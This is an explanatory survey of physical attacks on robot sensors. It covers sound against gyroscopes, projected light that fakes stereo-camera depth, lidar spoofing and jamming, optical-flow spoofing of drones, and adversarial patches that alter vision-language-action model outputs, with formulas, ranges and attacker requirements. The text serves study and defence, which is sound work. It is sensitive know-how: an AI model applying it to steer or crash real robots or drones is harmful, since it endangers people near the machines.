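# Physical attacks on robot sensors: projected light, sound against gyroscopes, and adversarial patches on vision-language-action models

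## How can false sensor readings make a robot move?

A physical-input attack on a robot changes the light, sound or other energy that reaches one of its sensors, so the sensor's output no longer matches the world. The attacker does not access the robot's software or break its encryption. The robot acts on the false measurement as it would on a true one, so it may turn, fall over or reach for the wrong place.

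Robots use sensor readings to control their motors, so an attacker who alters the readings can alter the robot's movements. Researchers have tried several such attacks, and three matter most for robots. Light projected into a camera can create false depth readings, making an obstacle seem nearer or farther than it is. Sound of the right frequency can make a motionless gyroscope register rotation. A printed pattern in a camera's view can change the movements a neural network outputs for a robot arm.

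### From a rotation to a motor command

When a two-wheeled balancing scooter begins to tip forward, its MEMS gyroscope, a chip containing a microscopic vibrating mass, measures the rotation. As the chip turns, the mass undergoes a sideways acceleration, which Tu, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Injected and Delivered*, give as a = −2ω × v, where ω is the rate of rotation and v is the velocity of the mass. Electrodes convert the resulting sideways displacement into a voltage. Ideally, this voltage is proportional to the quantity being measured, V(t) = α·s(t), where α is the sensor's sensitivity. Yu, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World*, point out that real sensors are not perfectly linear and that attackers can exploit this. An amplifier strengthens the voltage, and a filter, if the design has one, removes unwanted frequencies. An analogue-to-digital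 converter then samples the voltage, typically tens or hundreds of times a second in the devices that Tu and colleagues discuss, and outputs a stream of numbers.

A software state estimator adds up the rotation rates over time to obtain a tilt angle, θ(t) = θ(0) + ∫ω dt. It usually also uses readings from an accelerometer, which senses the direction of gravity, to slowly correct the angle. (Gyroscopes and accelerometers together make up an inertial measurement unit, or IMU.) The controller, also software, compares the estimated angle with the upright position and commands the motor to reduce the difference. The wheels turn, the tilt changes, and the gyroscope measures the change. In a robot that works from camera images, a neural network may replace the estimator and much of the controller, but the order of events is the same.

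A 2020 survey by Yan, Shin and colleagues, *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), models the hardware part of this path as a series of functions, xᵢ₊₁ = fᵢ(xᵢ, nᵢ). Each stage takes the signal from the previous stage, plus some noise, and passes on a result. An attack adds deliberate noise aᵢ at one or more stages so that the final output takes a value the attacker wants. Each stage has only the previous stage's output to work with, so later stages process a false signal that enters early as if it were true. Yan and colleagues call this a "chain of blind trust".

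### What encryption protects

Encryption and digital signatures protect a reading only after the converter has digitized it. A valid signature shows that a number came from a particular chip and wasn't altered on the way, but not that the chip was turning. If sound shakes the mass and the chip wrongly outputs 20 degrees per second, the chip signs that value and the controller receives a false reading with a valid signature.

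In *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, the first survey of the subject, Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2020) argue that cryptography has mostly solved secure communication between digital components, but that there is "no way to authenticate the measurement itself". Putting the sensor, converter and processor into one sealed chip with a protected digital output does not help, because sound still moves the mass inside. Acoustic attacks have succeeded against such chips. The survey excludes attacks that imitate a message, such as a forged radio message from a car's tyre-pressure sensor that can trigger a warning light, because cryptography can stop them.

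Sensors that emit their own signal are a partial exception. A lidar, which measures distance from the reflections of its own laser pulses, can vary the pulses unpredictably and reject echoes that do not match. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) include both steps among the known defences in *SoK*, a later survey with the same short title. A gyroscope or an ordinary camera sends out no such pulse, so it has no echo to check.

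### Signals of the wrong kind

A reading can be misleading without any weakness in the sensor. In an example from Yan and colleagues, a hairdryer pointed at a thermocouple, an electrical thermometer, raises the reading, which is correct for the air around the device. An out-of-band signal, by contrast, changes the output even though it lies outside the range or kind of signal the sensor was designed to measure. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen accordingly require that the attacker leave the measured quantity unchanged and produce a mismatch between that quantity and its digital version.

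Xiao and colleagues divide these signals into two kinds. *Out-of-range* signals carry the kind of energy the sensor is built to measure, but at a frequency or strength outside its intended range, such as ultrasound that a speech microphone picks up. *Cross-field* signals carry a different kind of energy. Laser light can produce a false sound recording in a microphone, and sound can move the mass in a gyroscope through resonance (the large vibration of a structure driven near its natural frequency). Aliasing, in which a converter samples a fast signal too rarely and records it as a slow one, can then make that vibration resemble ordinary motion. Datasheets rarely mention these effects because manufacturers mostly test sensors for accuracy with the signals they expect.

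Of the three attacks on robots, only sound against gyroscopes is clearly out-of-band, meaning that it uses a signal the sensor isn't designed to measure. Cameras are designed to measure visible light, and Giechaskiel and Rasmussen exclude it from the out-of-band category, along with false lidar echoes. Yan and colleagues do count false lidar echoes as attacks on the sensor, because their test is whether the sensor's output reflects reality. An adversarial patch, which is a printed pattern, is even less of an attack on the sensor, because the camera records it accurately and the error arises in the neural network that interprets the image. Xiao and colleagues omit such attacks because these exploit no flaw in the sensor.

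This distinction affects which repairs are possible. A gyroscope can still measure rotation inside a housing that absorbs ultrasound, but an ordinary camera would have no picture behind a filter that blocked all visible light.

### Disruption, bias and control

An attacker can disrupt a sensor by making its readings useless, or bias it by pushing the readings in a chosen direction. Controlling the robot, which means choosing how it moves, is much harder than either.

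A steady tone usually makes a gyroscope report a false rotation rate that swings back and forth as A·sin(2πεt), where ε is the frequency that remains after sampling. The positive and negative halves cancel over each full cycle, so the false angle returns to zero. This disruption may shake the machine badly, but its estimate of where it points does not drift. If the false rate also contains a constant bias b, the error in the angle grows as b·t, so a bias of two degrees per second produces an error of 60 degrees after 30 seconds.

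An attacker can do harm by biasing a sensor's reading, without finer control over it. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen describe an experiment in which radio waves sent through a thick wall raised an infant incubator's skin temperature reading by 3.4°C or lowered it by 4.5°C. An incubator that heats according to that reading would heat too little or too much.

To make a robot move in a chosen way, an attacker needs to know what effect the false sensor reading is having. In a recording from *Towards Adversarial Control Loops in Sensor Attacks* (2022), a self-balancing scooter's motor was still for the first five seconds. The researchers then injected a signal, and for 14 seconds the motor oscillated without moving in any particular direction. At 19 seconds they switched on an automatic process that used feedback from the scooter to adjust the signal in real time, which let them turn the wheel in a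 chosen direction and vary its speed.

Tu and colleagues had earlier done something similar by hand, inferring the direction of the false reading from how the device moved. Of the 25 devices they tested, 17 allowed this kind of indirect control, two allowed a very limited form of it, four were only disrupted, and two did not respond to the sound. The devices included phones, virtual-reality equipment and a soldering iron, so these results can't be used to estimate what share of robots could be controlled this way.

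### Open and closed loops

The effect of a false reading also depends on how the machine uses it. In an open loop, the machine follows the reading without comparing it to a goal state. One device Tu and colleagues tested was an electric screwdriver whose motor speed and direction depend on the angle through which the user turns the handle. A false angle reading set the motor spinning. The screwdriver did not recalibrate the angle, so the motor kept spinning after the sound stopped.

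In a closed loop, each action changes the next measurement, which shapes the next action. The balancing scooter works this way. Suppose it is upright and a false signal adds 5 degrees of forward lean to its estimated tilt. The controller drives the wheels forward to bring them under the body, but because the body was upright, this tips it backwards. The gyroscope also measures this real movement, so the estimated tilt falls until it is close to zero. By then, the scooter is leaning about 5 degrees backwards.

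If θ is the true tilt and e is the error, the estimated tilt is θ + e. A controller that drives this estimate to zero drives the true tilt to −e, and a more precise controller only brings it closer to −e. A two-wheeled robot that leans has to keep accelerating in the direction of the lean or fall over, so an error in the estimate can make it travel. The accelerometer's measurement of gravity will correct the estimate, but slowly.

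Feedback control offers some protection against false readings. Xiao and colleagues note that flight controllers tolerate most false oscillations faster than about five cycles per second, much as they tolerate other noise and disturbances. Slow or one-sided errors cause more trouble. Feedback can correct for a gust of wind because the sensor measures the wind's effect, but it cannot correct for the sensor's own error unless other information reveals it.

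Experiments support part of this account. Tu and colleagues made the motors of two scooters follow a false tilt in direction and speed, but they had lifted the wheels off the ground, so the tests showed the controller's first response but not what happens when the wheels grip and the body tips. Across their sample, they achieved indirect control over 6 of 10 closed-loop devices and 11 of 15 open-loop ones. The groups are too small and too mixed to attribute the difference in success rates to the loop.

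### Robots that act from images

A vision-language-action model, or VLA model, is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup on the plate", into robot actions. It usually outputs a short series of small movements, each specifying how far to shift the gripper along each axis, how far to rotate it, and whether to open or close it. Each independent component of motion is one degree of freedom, and how the model encodes these components affects what an attacker can do to them. The robot carries out some or all of the series, the camera supplies a new image, and the model produces the next series. This is also a closed loop, but the arm may make several movements before a new image affects it. A patch that stays in view can affect every series of movements.

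Such a model often has no explicit intermediate value, such as a tilt angle or distance, that an engineer could compare with a second sensor. But crude interference may achieve little. Xiao and colleagues observe that neural networks tolerate a fair amount of noise, and that it is hard to predict how a corrupted measurement will affect the network's output. Attackers therefore use optimisation to find the pattern or signal that shifts the output most.

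### What the attacker needs

Nearly all of this research assumes that the attacker cannot touch the robot. *SenTrojan* (2026) instead examines an attacker who adds hidden analogue circuitry to a sensor before installation and later activates it with a physical signal from outside. Its experiments cover 14 sensors. An attacker with this access to the supply chain does not need to find an accidental weakness, as attackers using projected light, sound or patches must. Those three kinds of attack each have different requirements for exploiting a weakness.

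An attacker using sound mainly needs to be close to the target and to have an identical device to study beforehand, because gyroscopes differ in the frequencies at which they resonate. Tu and colleagues assumed an attacker several metres away. They saw effects at up to 7.8 metres, and estimated that the practical range for control was between a third and a half of the maximum distance for each device. An attacker who steers by watching the machine's response also needs to keep the machine in view.

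An attacker using light needs a clear line of sight to the lens and a steady aim. Distance is less of an obstacle because a laser beam spreads little. Xiao and colleagues cite attacks that overwhelmed optical sensors from more than 10 metres away, but add that keeping the beam on target at that range often takes a fixed installation. An attacker can blind a camera while knowing almost nothing about it, but must know how it computes distance to make a false object appear at a chosen depth.

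Once in place, a patch needs no power source and nobody nearby. The attacker has to get it into the camera's view at a size and angle at which it still works. Getting access to the model is harder. With white-box access, meaning access to the network's internals, the attacker can calculate how each change to the pattern alters the robot's actions. Without it, the attacker can make the patch using a different model and rely on it also working against the target, which is called transfer. For this attack, a copy of the network is more useful than a copy of the robot, and developers have published several VLA models for anyone to download.

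## How does projected light falsify a robot's sense of distance?

A camera image records the direction of each point in a scene but not its distance. Robots recover the distance by comparing two images, by projecting a known pattern and measuring its distortion, or by timing how long light takes to travel out and back. Outside light can interfere with each method, and the effects can range from a hole in the depth map to a false obstacle at a distance the attacker chose. The best evidence from a real robot is for attacks on cameras that compare two images.

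### Distance from two images

A stereo camera has two lenses side by side, facing the same way. A nearby object appears in noticeably different places in the two images, and a distant one in almost the same place. The difference in position is called the disparity, and the robot uses simple geometry to calculate distance from it.

Suppose a point lies a distance Z ahead of the left lens and X to its right. The left camera records the point at x₁ = fX/Z pixels from the centre of its image, where f is the focal length in pixels. The right lens sits a distance B (the baseline) further along, so from there the point is only X − B to the right, and the right camera records it at x₂ = f(X − B)/Z. Subtracting removes X:

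d = x₁ − x₂ = fB/Z, and therefore Z = fB/d.

If a stereo camera has a focal length f of 700 pixels and a baseline B of 0.12 metres, then fB = 84. An object with a disparity of 8.4 pixels is 84 ÷ 8.4 = 10 metres away. If the software wrongly pairs two points that are 42 pixels apart, it computes 2 metres instead. A robot that avoids anything within 3 metres would then brake or swerve unnecessarily.

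Because the calculated distance is proportional to 1/d, the same error in the disparity d shifts the estimate more for far objects than for near ones. One extra pixel of disparity makes an object at 10 metres appear about a metre nearer, but an object at 2 metres appear 5 centimetres nearer.

The manufacturer fixes the focal length f and the distance between the lenses B, so an attacker who can't touch the camera has to change the disparity d. To find d, the software must match each pixel in the left image to the pixel in the right image that shows the same point. This step, called stereo matching, looks for patches of similar brightness, colour and shape in plausible positions. The software usually can't detect when two similar patches belong to different things.

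### Two lights and a false match

In *DoubleStar*, presented at USENIX Security in 2022, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2021) exploited this using only two bright lights. Their attacker has no access to the camera's images or software and does not know which matching method the camera uses.

The attacker aims a separate light at each lens. Some of the light spills onto the other lens, so each image may contain two glares, but the brighter one comes from the light aimed at that lens. The software pairs the brightest glare in the left image with the brightest in the right. These glares come from different lights, so the disparity between them doesn't correspond to any real object.

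Let the lights be a distance s apart and a distance z from the camera. Suppose that the beams cross, so that the light on the camera's right shines into its left lens and the light on its left shines into its right lens. A single light at that distance would have a disparity of fB/z. The gap between the two lights adds fs/z, for a total of f(B + s)/z, and the stereo formula gives

Z(false) = zB/(B + s).

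This is always less than z, so the false obstacle appears nearer than the lights. If the lights are 1 metre apart and 4 metres from the camera in the earlier example, the disparity rises from 21 pixels to 196, and the camera reports an obstacle at 0.43 metres.

If the beams do not cross, the gap between the lights is subtracted and the disparity becomes f(B − s)/z. Lights closer together than the lenses would appear too far away. Lights further apart than the lenses would give a negative disparity (−154 pixels in the example), which no object in front of the camera could produce. But each glare covers many pixels, and Zhou and colleagues found that the software could still match parts of the two glares and report a large distance.

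DoubleStar's other form uses lens flare, the ghost images that appear when light bounces between the glass surfaces inside a lens. Anti-reflection coatings suppress most of these, but a strong white light still leaves a green spot, or "orb". The orb appears opposite the light's image across the center of the image, so a glare at (a, b) produces an orb at (−a, −b).

That reversal changes the sign of the disparity. Uncrossed beams, which gave −154 pixels between the glares, give +154 between the orbs, and the false distance is zB/(s − B), or 0.55 metres in the example. The false obstacle is nearer than the lights as long as the lights are more than twice as far apart as the lenses. With crossed beams, the glares produce a near obstacle and the orbs produce an impossible one, so an attacker can create a near obstacle with either arrangement.

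Zhou and colleagues also tried shining both lights into both lenses. If the brightness were perfectly even, the software would match each light with itself and find its true distance. In practice, small differences in brightness cause the software to make a false match. The attacker can't control which match occurs but can attack from farther away, because keeping the two beams apart means using only their weak outer edges.

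The attack works on several stereo-matching programs. Zhou and colleagues pasted bright patches into ordinary stereo images and corrupted the output of two classic block-matching methods and three neural networks. Images from real attacks also made the networks produce false depths in every case but one, in which the orbs were missing from AANet's output, perhaps because the network smoothed them away.

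### How far and how accurately it worked

The physical tests covered two stereo cameras sold for robots, the ZED and the Intel RealSense D415, and a consumer drone, the DJI Phantom 4 Pro V2, which uses stereo cameras to avoid obstacles. The light came from two projectors a metre apart outdoors. Zhou and colleagues tried each arrangement three times per experiment, which is enough to show that an effect exists but not how reliably it occurs.

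The researchers could not read the drone's images, so they relied on the obstacle distance shown on its controller, which changes in steps of half a metre. They counted an attack as successful if that distance fell below 6 metres, where the drone's avoidance system begins to act.

At night, crossed beams worked much as the formula predicts: the drone reported an obstacle at 0.5 to 1 metre whenever the projectors were 1 to 8 metres away. By day, it reported one at 0.5 to 2 metres with the projectors up to 6 metres away. With uncrossed beams, the orbs should have produced an obstacle within about a metre. At night they did so with the projectors up to 3 metres away, but from 4 to 8 metres the drone reported 10.5 metres or more, probably because the glares, rather than the orbs, were determining the reading. Beams that covered both lenses worked from further away, but with the projectors 5 metres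 away at night, the readings ranged from 0.5 to 16 metres.

Zhou and colleagues report a maximum range of 15 metres at night and 8 metres by day. But at night, with the projectors 14 or 15 metres away, the false obstacle appeared more than 10 metres from the drone, too far to trigger the avoidance system. Such a reading might disguise a nearer object, but it would not stop the drone. The greatest distance at which the attack met the paper's definition of success was 13 metres. The paper gives the daytime limit for attacking the drone as 8 metres in one place and 7 in another. The ZED was vulnerable up to 11 metres by day.

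"Daytime" here meant 4,000 lux, about the light of an overcast day. Direct sunshine can be more than ten times brighter, and Zhou and colleagues found that the attack weakened above 4,000 lux. The camera's automatic exposure shortens in strong light, so the real background becomes clear and the projected light stands out less. The attack's range on a sunny day is therefore likely to be shorter than 8 metres.

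The cameras also differed in ways that geometry does not explain. By day, orbs still produced a false depth on the ZED at 9 to 11 metres, where glares no longer did. On the drone, orbs usually failed by day and glares succeeded, probably because the exposure control had dimmed the orbs. An attacker would therefore want to test the method on the same model of camera first, even though the attack requires no knowledge of the camera's software.

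At night, the attack worked even from outside the cameras' field of view. The drone's cameras cover 30 degrees to either side, but the attack succeeded from about 45 degrees off-centre at distances of 3 to 6 metres because the light still entered the lens and caused flare.

### From a false obstacle to a moving drone

Zhou and colleagues first used simulation to study how the drone responds to false distances. They connected the open-source flight software ArduPilot to Microsoft's AirSim simulator through a program that altered the depth data directly. By adding false obstacles, they could halt the simulated drone, make it back away, shake it by switching an obstacle on and off, or push it left by placing one at its front right. They could also make it ignore a real obstacle by replacing the true distance with a large one. The simulation involved no projected light, so these results show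 how a drone would respond to perfectly controlled false depths, which two projectors do not provide.

In real flights, the attack stopped the DJI drone from 7 metres away. The drone was in a mode that makes it brake and hover when it detects an obstacle. In this mode the avoidance system overrides the pilot, so the drone stayed in place while the pilot pushed the stick forward.

To push the drone off course, Zhou and colleagues switched it to a mode in which it follows a moving subject and steers around obstacles. They replaced the projectors with two powerful flashlights, which are easier to aim by hand. From about 7 metres, the lights made the drone drift off its path, and moving them side to side made it shake.

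These flights show that projected light can stop a real drone and push it aside, but not that an attacker can choose its route. The paper reports neither a success rate for the flights nor how closely a drone followed an intended path. The drone was also an easy target, flying at 1 metre per second and 2 to 3 metres above the ground, and Zhou and colleagues note that a fast or high-flying drone is harder to hit. They did not make a real drone fly into an obstacle by hiding the obstacle from it, though the far-away readings suggest that this may be possible.

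Polarising filters on the lens stopped neither the glare nor the orbs. A lens hood can block flare from lights outside the picture, but it narrows the view and has no effect on a light in front of the camera. Zhou and colleagues suggest checking for over-saturated pixels, which would catch the glare but could also flag the sun or headlights.

### Cameras that supply their own light

Stereo matching fails on a blank white wall, where every patch looks the same. Active stereo cameras therefore project infrared dots onto the scene. Grunnet-Jepsen, Sweetser and colleagues explain in *Projectors for Intel® RealSense™ Depth Cameras D4xx*, a paper from the manufacturer, that the software does not need to know the pattern, because the dots only give the two cameras something to match. Pointing a second camera's projector at the same wall usually improves the measurement, because it adds texture.

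So outside light can help or harm the same camera, depending on where it lands. A dot on a wall is a real point in space, and both lenses record it with the correct disparity. Light shone into the lenses has no fixed place in the scene, and DoubleStar used it to make a RealSense D415 report an obstacle at about half a metre when the projectors were 10 metres away. Grunnet-Jepsen and colleagues put the D415's baseline at about 5.5 centimetres, and with that value the formula for crossed beams gives almost the same distance.

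Zhou and colleagues repeated this test with the D415's infrared projector switched on, and the false obstacle remained. They understood the camera to combine stereo depth with depth from the infrared pattern, so they took this as a sign that the attack can defeat sensor fusion, which combines several measurements. But Grunnet-Jepsen and colleagues describe the projector's dots as added texture for the same stereo matching. If so, the D415 measures distance in only one way, and the result is weak evidence that the attack would fool robots that compare a stereo camera with a different kind of sensor.

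A structured-light camera has a projector in place of one of a stereo camera's two lenses, and its software triangulates between the projected pattern and the single camera's view of it, as *Large Language Models and 3D Vision for Intelligent Robotic Perception and Autonomy* (2025) describes. The software must recognise each stripe or group of dots to know where that light left the projector. Grunnet-Jepsen and colleagues say that this need for a stable, known pattern makes such cameras, including two of Intel's own RealSense models, more susceptible to outside interference. The optics support their claim, because strong light at the same wavelength would wash out the pattern and leave holes in the depth map. To create a false obstacle, an attacker would have to imitate part of the pattern and shift it, which requires knowing the pattern and aiming steadily.

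A time-of-flight camera measures how long its own light takes to return. If the round trip takes a time t, the distance is Z = ct/2, where c is the speed of light, so an error of one nanosecond changes the measured distance by 15 centimetres. Many of these cameras vary the brightness of their light at a frequency F and measure how far the returning wave lags behind the emitted one, rather than timing separate pulses. A lag of φ radians gives a distance of Z = cφ/(4πF).

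Steady outside light adds the same amount to every part of the wave, so it mostly adds noise until it saturates the sensor. But light that flickers at F combines with the true reflection, and the camera measures the lag of the combined wave. Something similar happens without an attacker when light bounces off several surfaces before reaching the camera. *Large Language Models and 3D Vision for Intelligent Robotic Perception and Autonomy* notes that these reflections have long caused depth errors for robots, especially near corners and shiny objects.

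There is little direct evidence of deliberate light attacks on robots' structured-light and time-of-flight cameras. Based on the physics, blinding such a camera seems easy and making a false obstacle appear at a chosen distance seems hard, but an attack's range and success rate cannot be determined from physics alone.

### Lidar and the evidence from cars

A lidar is also a time-of-flight sensor. It sends laser pulses in many directions and assembles the echoes into a point cloud, a three-dimensional map of the surfaces around it. An attacker can add a point by firing a laser pulse that the lidar registers as an echo. A pulse that arrives 33 nanoseconds after the lidar fires creates a point 5 metres away.

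Nearly all the research on this attack concerns cars. *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors* (Petit and colleagues, 2015) included early laboratory attacks on a lidar. One attack relayed the lidar's own pulses back to it from another position. A relayed pulse always arrives late, so the false points appeared farther away than the attacker's device. Shin and colleagues later removed this limit by using the lidar's regular firing sequence. A device that has detected one pulse can predict the next and fire early enough to create a false point closer to the lidar than the device is.

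Adding false points to a lidar's data does not necessarily make driving software detect an obstacle. Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, tried to make Baidu's Apollo driving software detect an object about 5 metres in front of a car. They attacked a Velodyne VLP-16 lidar indoors and added the resulting points to data that Baidu had recorded on real roads. Apollo detected no obstacle when they replayed the points unchanged, placed them at 100 different angles, or tried 100 random patterns. The attack could cover only 8 degrees horizontally, far less than a real car spans at that distance, and Apollo's neural network did not classify the small cluster as an object.

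Cao and colleagues then searched for arrangements of points that the network would mistake for an object. They assumed white-box access to the network and limited themselves to 60 points, the most they could produce stably. Standard optimisation succeeded about 30% of the time, because it often stopped at an arrangement that was better than its neighbours but not good enough. Starting the search from many different positions raised the success rate to about 75%. They tested the effects on driving only in Apollo's simulator, where the false obstacles made a moving car brake hard and kept a waiting car from leaving a junction.

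Later attacks depended less on the network's weaknesses. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) used about 200 spoofed points and did not need access to the network's internals. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, raised the number above 6,000 with better optics and electronics. That is enough to draw the shape of a car or a person, so an attacker no longer has to exploit a flaw in the detector.

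But of the nine lidars they tested, only the VLP-16, which almost every earlier study had used, allowed an attacker to inject a chosen pattern. Many newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses or give them a recognisable "fingerprint", so an outside device cannot easily predict when to fire or what to send. Much of the earlier research on false objects therefore applies to an ageing sensor.

Attacks that hide an object proved more durable. A 2022 attack, *You Can't See Me*, placed false echoes closer than the lidar's minimum range. The lidar discarded them, and the genuine echoes from the same directions disappeared too. This attack, too, depended on predicting the lidar's firing sequence. Sato and colleagues then removed that requirement by firing pulses at a much higher rate than the lidar does, which produces so many false echoes that the true points are lost among random ones. Their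 method removed more than 5,000 points from an area of 10 by 10 metres, enough to hide five cars, and it worked on newer lidars. An earlier attempt with a continuous laser had hidden a metal plate about 40 centimetres wide for less than four seconds.

Varying a lidar's pulses protects it well against fake obstacles of a chosen shape, but much less against jamming. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) starts from the same conclusion and proposes that the lidar keep the full record of the light it receives, from which a neural network would reconstruct the scene.

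Researchers have also studied attacks on a vehicle's estimate of its own position. A vehicle can locate itself by matching its point cloud to a map, so false or missing points can shift that estimate. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) examined this risk for three common matching methods, and *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) continues the work with injected points that change over time. Shifting the estimate comes closer to steering the vehicle than creating a false obstacle does, because the vehicle leaves its intended path when it corrects for the false position.

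It is uncertain how much of this applies to robots. A given lidar is open to the same attack on a robot as on a car, and a slow robot in a corridor is easier to aim at. Keeping a laser on the sensor of a moving car from the roadside remains a serious difficulty, according to *WIP* (2024), a work-in-progress paper on attacks at cruising speed. Some robots also stop for any group of points within a set distance, without using a neural network to classify it, so the 60 points that Apollo ignored might be enough to stop them. But a robot may carry a newer lidar, look for different objects or combine its readings differently, so success rates measured on car software can't be carried over to it.

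### Steering a drone through its downward camera

Many drones use a downward-facing camera to hold their position. Software tracks small, distinct features on the ground, usually corners, from one image to the next. If the features shift to the right, the software assumes that the ground is still and the drone has drifted left, so it steers the drone back to the right.

The shift is known as optical flow. Brighente, in *Drones Security and Privacy*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Padua, describes the usual way of computing it, the Lucas–Kanade method. The method assumes that a feature keeps its brightness as it moves. If Iₓ and I_y are the changes in brightness across the image in the two directions and I_t is the change over time, then each pixel near a feature should satisfy

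Iₓvₓ + I_y v_y = −I_t,

where vₓ and v_y are the speeds to be found. One equation can't determine two unknowns, so the method uses a small window of pixels and finds the pair of speeds that fits them best. It then multiplies by the height above the ground and divides by the focal length to turn pixels per second into metres per second.

These equations don't distinguish the corner of a floor tile from the corner of a projected shape. An attacker can project bright, sharp-edged patterns onto the ground and move them. The drone follows them because its software treats their movement as its own drift.

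A simple model shows how closely the drone follows the projection. Suppose the software averages the motion of all the features, a share p of them belong to the projection, and the projection moves at speed u. If the drone moves at speed v, the average motion in its camera is p(u − v) + (1 − p)(−v) = pu − v. The controller adjusts the drone's speed to bring this average to zero, so the drone settles at v = pu. It matches the projection's speed if the attacker controls every feature, and moves at half that speed if the attacker controls half of them. This is consistent with Brighente's observation that the attacker needs to create many corners. The attack should be easier over a plain floor than over a patterned carpet, which supplies many genuine features.

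Davidson, Wu and colleagues (*Controlling UAVs with Sensor Input Spoofing Attacks*, 2016) demonstrated the attack on two real drones, an AR.Drone 2.0 and an ArduCopter running on an APM 2.5 flight controller. They also used simulation to study how well an attacker could deceive the Lucas–Kanade method. Zhou and colleagues say the attack reaches no more than 3 metres, indoors, and describe it as the first to achieve continuous control of a drone. The attacker moves the pattern to give the drone a direction to follow, which controls it more directly than pushing it with a false obstacle, as DoubleStar does.

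Davidson and colleagues also proposed a defence based on RANSAC, a method that takes small random samples of the features, computes the motion each sample implies and keeps the result that fits the most features. It would reject a few projected corners moving against the rest of the floor as errors, whereas a plain average would include them and make the drone drift with them. The defence fails if the projected features outnumber the genuine ones, because RANSAC will then select the false motion.

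### Which effects have reached real robots

Other work from 2025 and 2026 attacks the depth cameras that robots carry without using projected light. *DepthVanish* (2025) used printed patches designed to disappear from a stereo camera's depth map, and tested them digitally and physically. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) placed a scratched glass cover over only one lens of a RealSense stereo camera. The measured depth, which had been stable and close to the true distance, became wrong. This attack requires physical access to the camera, but the result is also relevant to DoubleStar because it shows that corrupting one image is enough. The clean image can't correct the corrupted one because the camera calculates depth by comparing the two.

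*UC Irvine Researchers Expose Critical Security Vulnerability in Autonomous Drones* (Bell, 2026) describes FlyTrap, an attack in which an umbrella printed with a computer-generated design draws an autonomous drone steadily closer to the person holding the umbrella. That person could then catch the drone in a net or make it crash. Like other adversarial patches, the umbrella deceives the software rather than the camera.

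The table separates the light-based results by effect and by what the researchers tested.

| Work | Sensor | Main effect | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Stereo camera | Creates a near obstacle | Two cameras and a real drone, which stopped, drifted and shook |
| Zhou and colleagues | Stereo camera | Hides an obstacle behind a large false distance | Simulated flight, with some far-away readings on the real drone |
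| Davidson and colleagues | Downward camera | Steers | Two real drones |
| Cao and colleagues | Lidar | Creates an obstacle | Real lidar indoors, simulated car |
| Sato and colleagues | Lidar | Creates objects on one old model, hides them on newer ones | Nine lidars and car detection software |
| *You Can't See Me* | Lidar | Hides an obstacle | Lidar of a type used on cars |
| *SLAMSpoof* | Lidar | Shifts the estimated position | Localisation methods for vehicles |

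Two research groups ran all the tests on real robots in the table, and they used only small drones, not wheeled robots, legged robots or arms. The evidence for hiding real obstacles comes mainly from car lidars, although hiding an obstacle is probably more dangerous than faking one when a robot works near people. A robot that reacts to a false obstacle will often stop, which is safe for most machines on the ground, but one that misses a real obstacle keeps moving towards it.

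## Why does sound make a gyroscope report rotation?

Sound of the right frequency can push a gyroscope's vibrating mass sideways, just as rotation does. The electronics measure the movement but not its cause, so they output a rotation rate in both cases.

### How the chip measures rotation

The mass hangs on tiny springs. Electronics keep it swinging back and forth thousands of times a second along one line, the driving direction. The springs also let it move at right angles to that line, in the sensing direction, but in an ideal chip it moves that way only when the chip turns.

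When the chip turns, the mass tends to carry on in a straight line while the frame around it rotates. Relative to the chip, the mass swerves as if something had pushed it sideways. This apparent push is the Coriolis force. Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Un-Rocking Drones*, equate it with the pull of the springs, which in magnitude gives

kx = 2mωv, and therefore x = 2mωv/k,

where m is the mass, v its speed in the driving direction, ω the chip's rotation rate, k the stiffness of the springs and x the sideways displacement. If the chip turns twice as fast, the mass moves twice as far.

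The chip measures x electrically. A fixed plate on each side of the mass forms a capacitor with it. The capacitance rises as the gap narrows, so a sideways movement of the mass raises it on one side and lowers it on the other. A circuit turns the difference into a voltage.

The Coriolis force reverses each time the mass reverses direction, so a steady turn produces a voltage that oscillates at the driving frequency. The size of that oscillation gives the rotation rate. To recover the rate, the chip multiplies the voltage by a copy of the driving signal and smooths the result. Multiplying two waves of the same frequency produces a constant part, which remains after smoothing.

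### How sound moves the same mass

A mass on a spring has a natural frequency, f₀ = (1/2π)√(k/m), at which it vibrates most readily. Sound pushes on it in a regular rhythm. If the peak force is P and the sound's frequency is f, the standard formula for a driven oscillator gives the size of the vibration as

x = (P/4π²m) / √((f₀² − f²)² + (f₀f/Q)²).

Q is higher when the structure loses less energy in each cycle. When f equals f₀, the first term under the root is zero and x becomes QP/k, which is Q times the displacement that a steady force of the same size would cause. With a Q of 1,000, a very weak force can therefore produce a measurable movement, but only if the tone is close to the natural frequency. If that frequency is 20,000 Hz, a tone 100 Hz too high moves the mass only a tenth as far as a tone at exactly 20,000 Hz.

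Manufacturers usually place these resonances above 20,000 Hz, the upper limit of human hearing, so that everyday noise won't disturb the chip. An attacker can still excite them with an ultrasonic source.

Researchers explain the sideways movement in different ways. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen cite a mathematical model in which the main cause is misalignment. The driving and sensing directions are not exactly at right angles, so some movement in one carries over into the other. Jeong and colleagues treat the sound as pushing the mass directly in the sensing direction. They calculate that the sound's push in the driving direction, acting through the Coriolis force, adds less than a thousandth as much.

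In either case, the false movement passes through the same multiplication as a real one. Multiplying two waves of different frequencies leaves no constant part, but it does leave a slower wave at the difference between them. If Ω(t) is the true rotation rate, F the frequency of the sound and F_d the driving frequency, the chip measures approximately

Ω(t) + A·cos(2π|F − F_d|t + φ),

where A is the size of the false rotation and φ its starting point in the cycle. Jeong and colleagues checked this on real gyroscopes. A tone of about 27,000 Hz made a motionless chip report an oscillation at 89 Hz. Shaking the chip without sound gave oscillations at 35 and 70 Hz, and shaking it with the sound on gave all three and no other noticeable peak. The sound had added a false rotation to the real one without otherwise distorting it.

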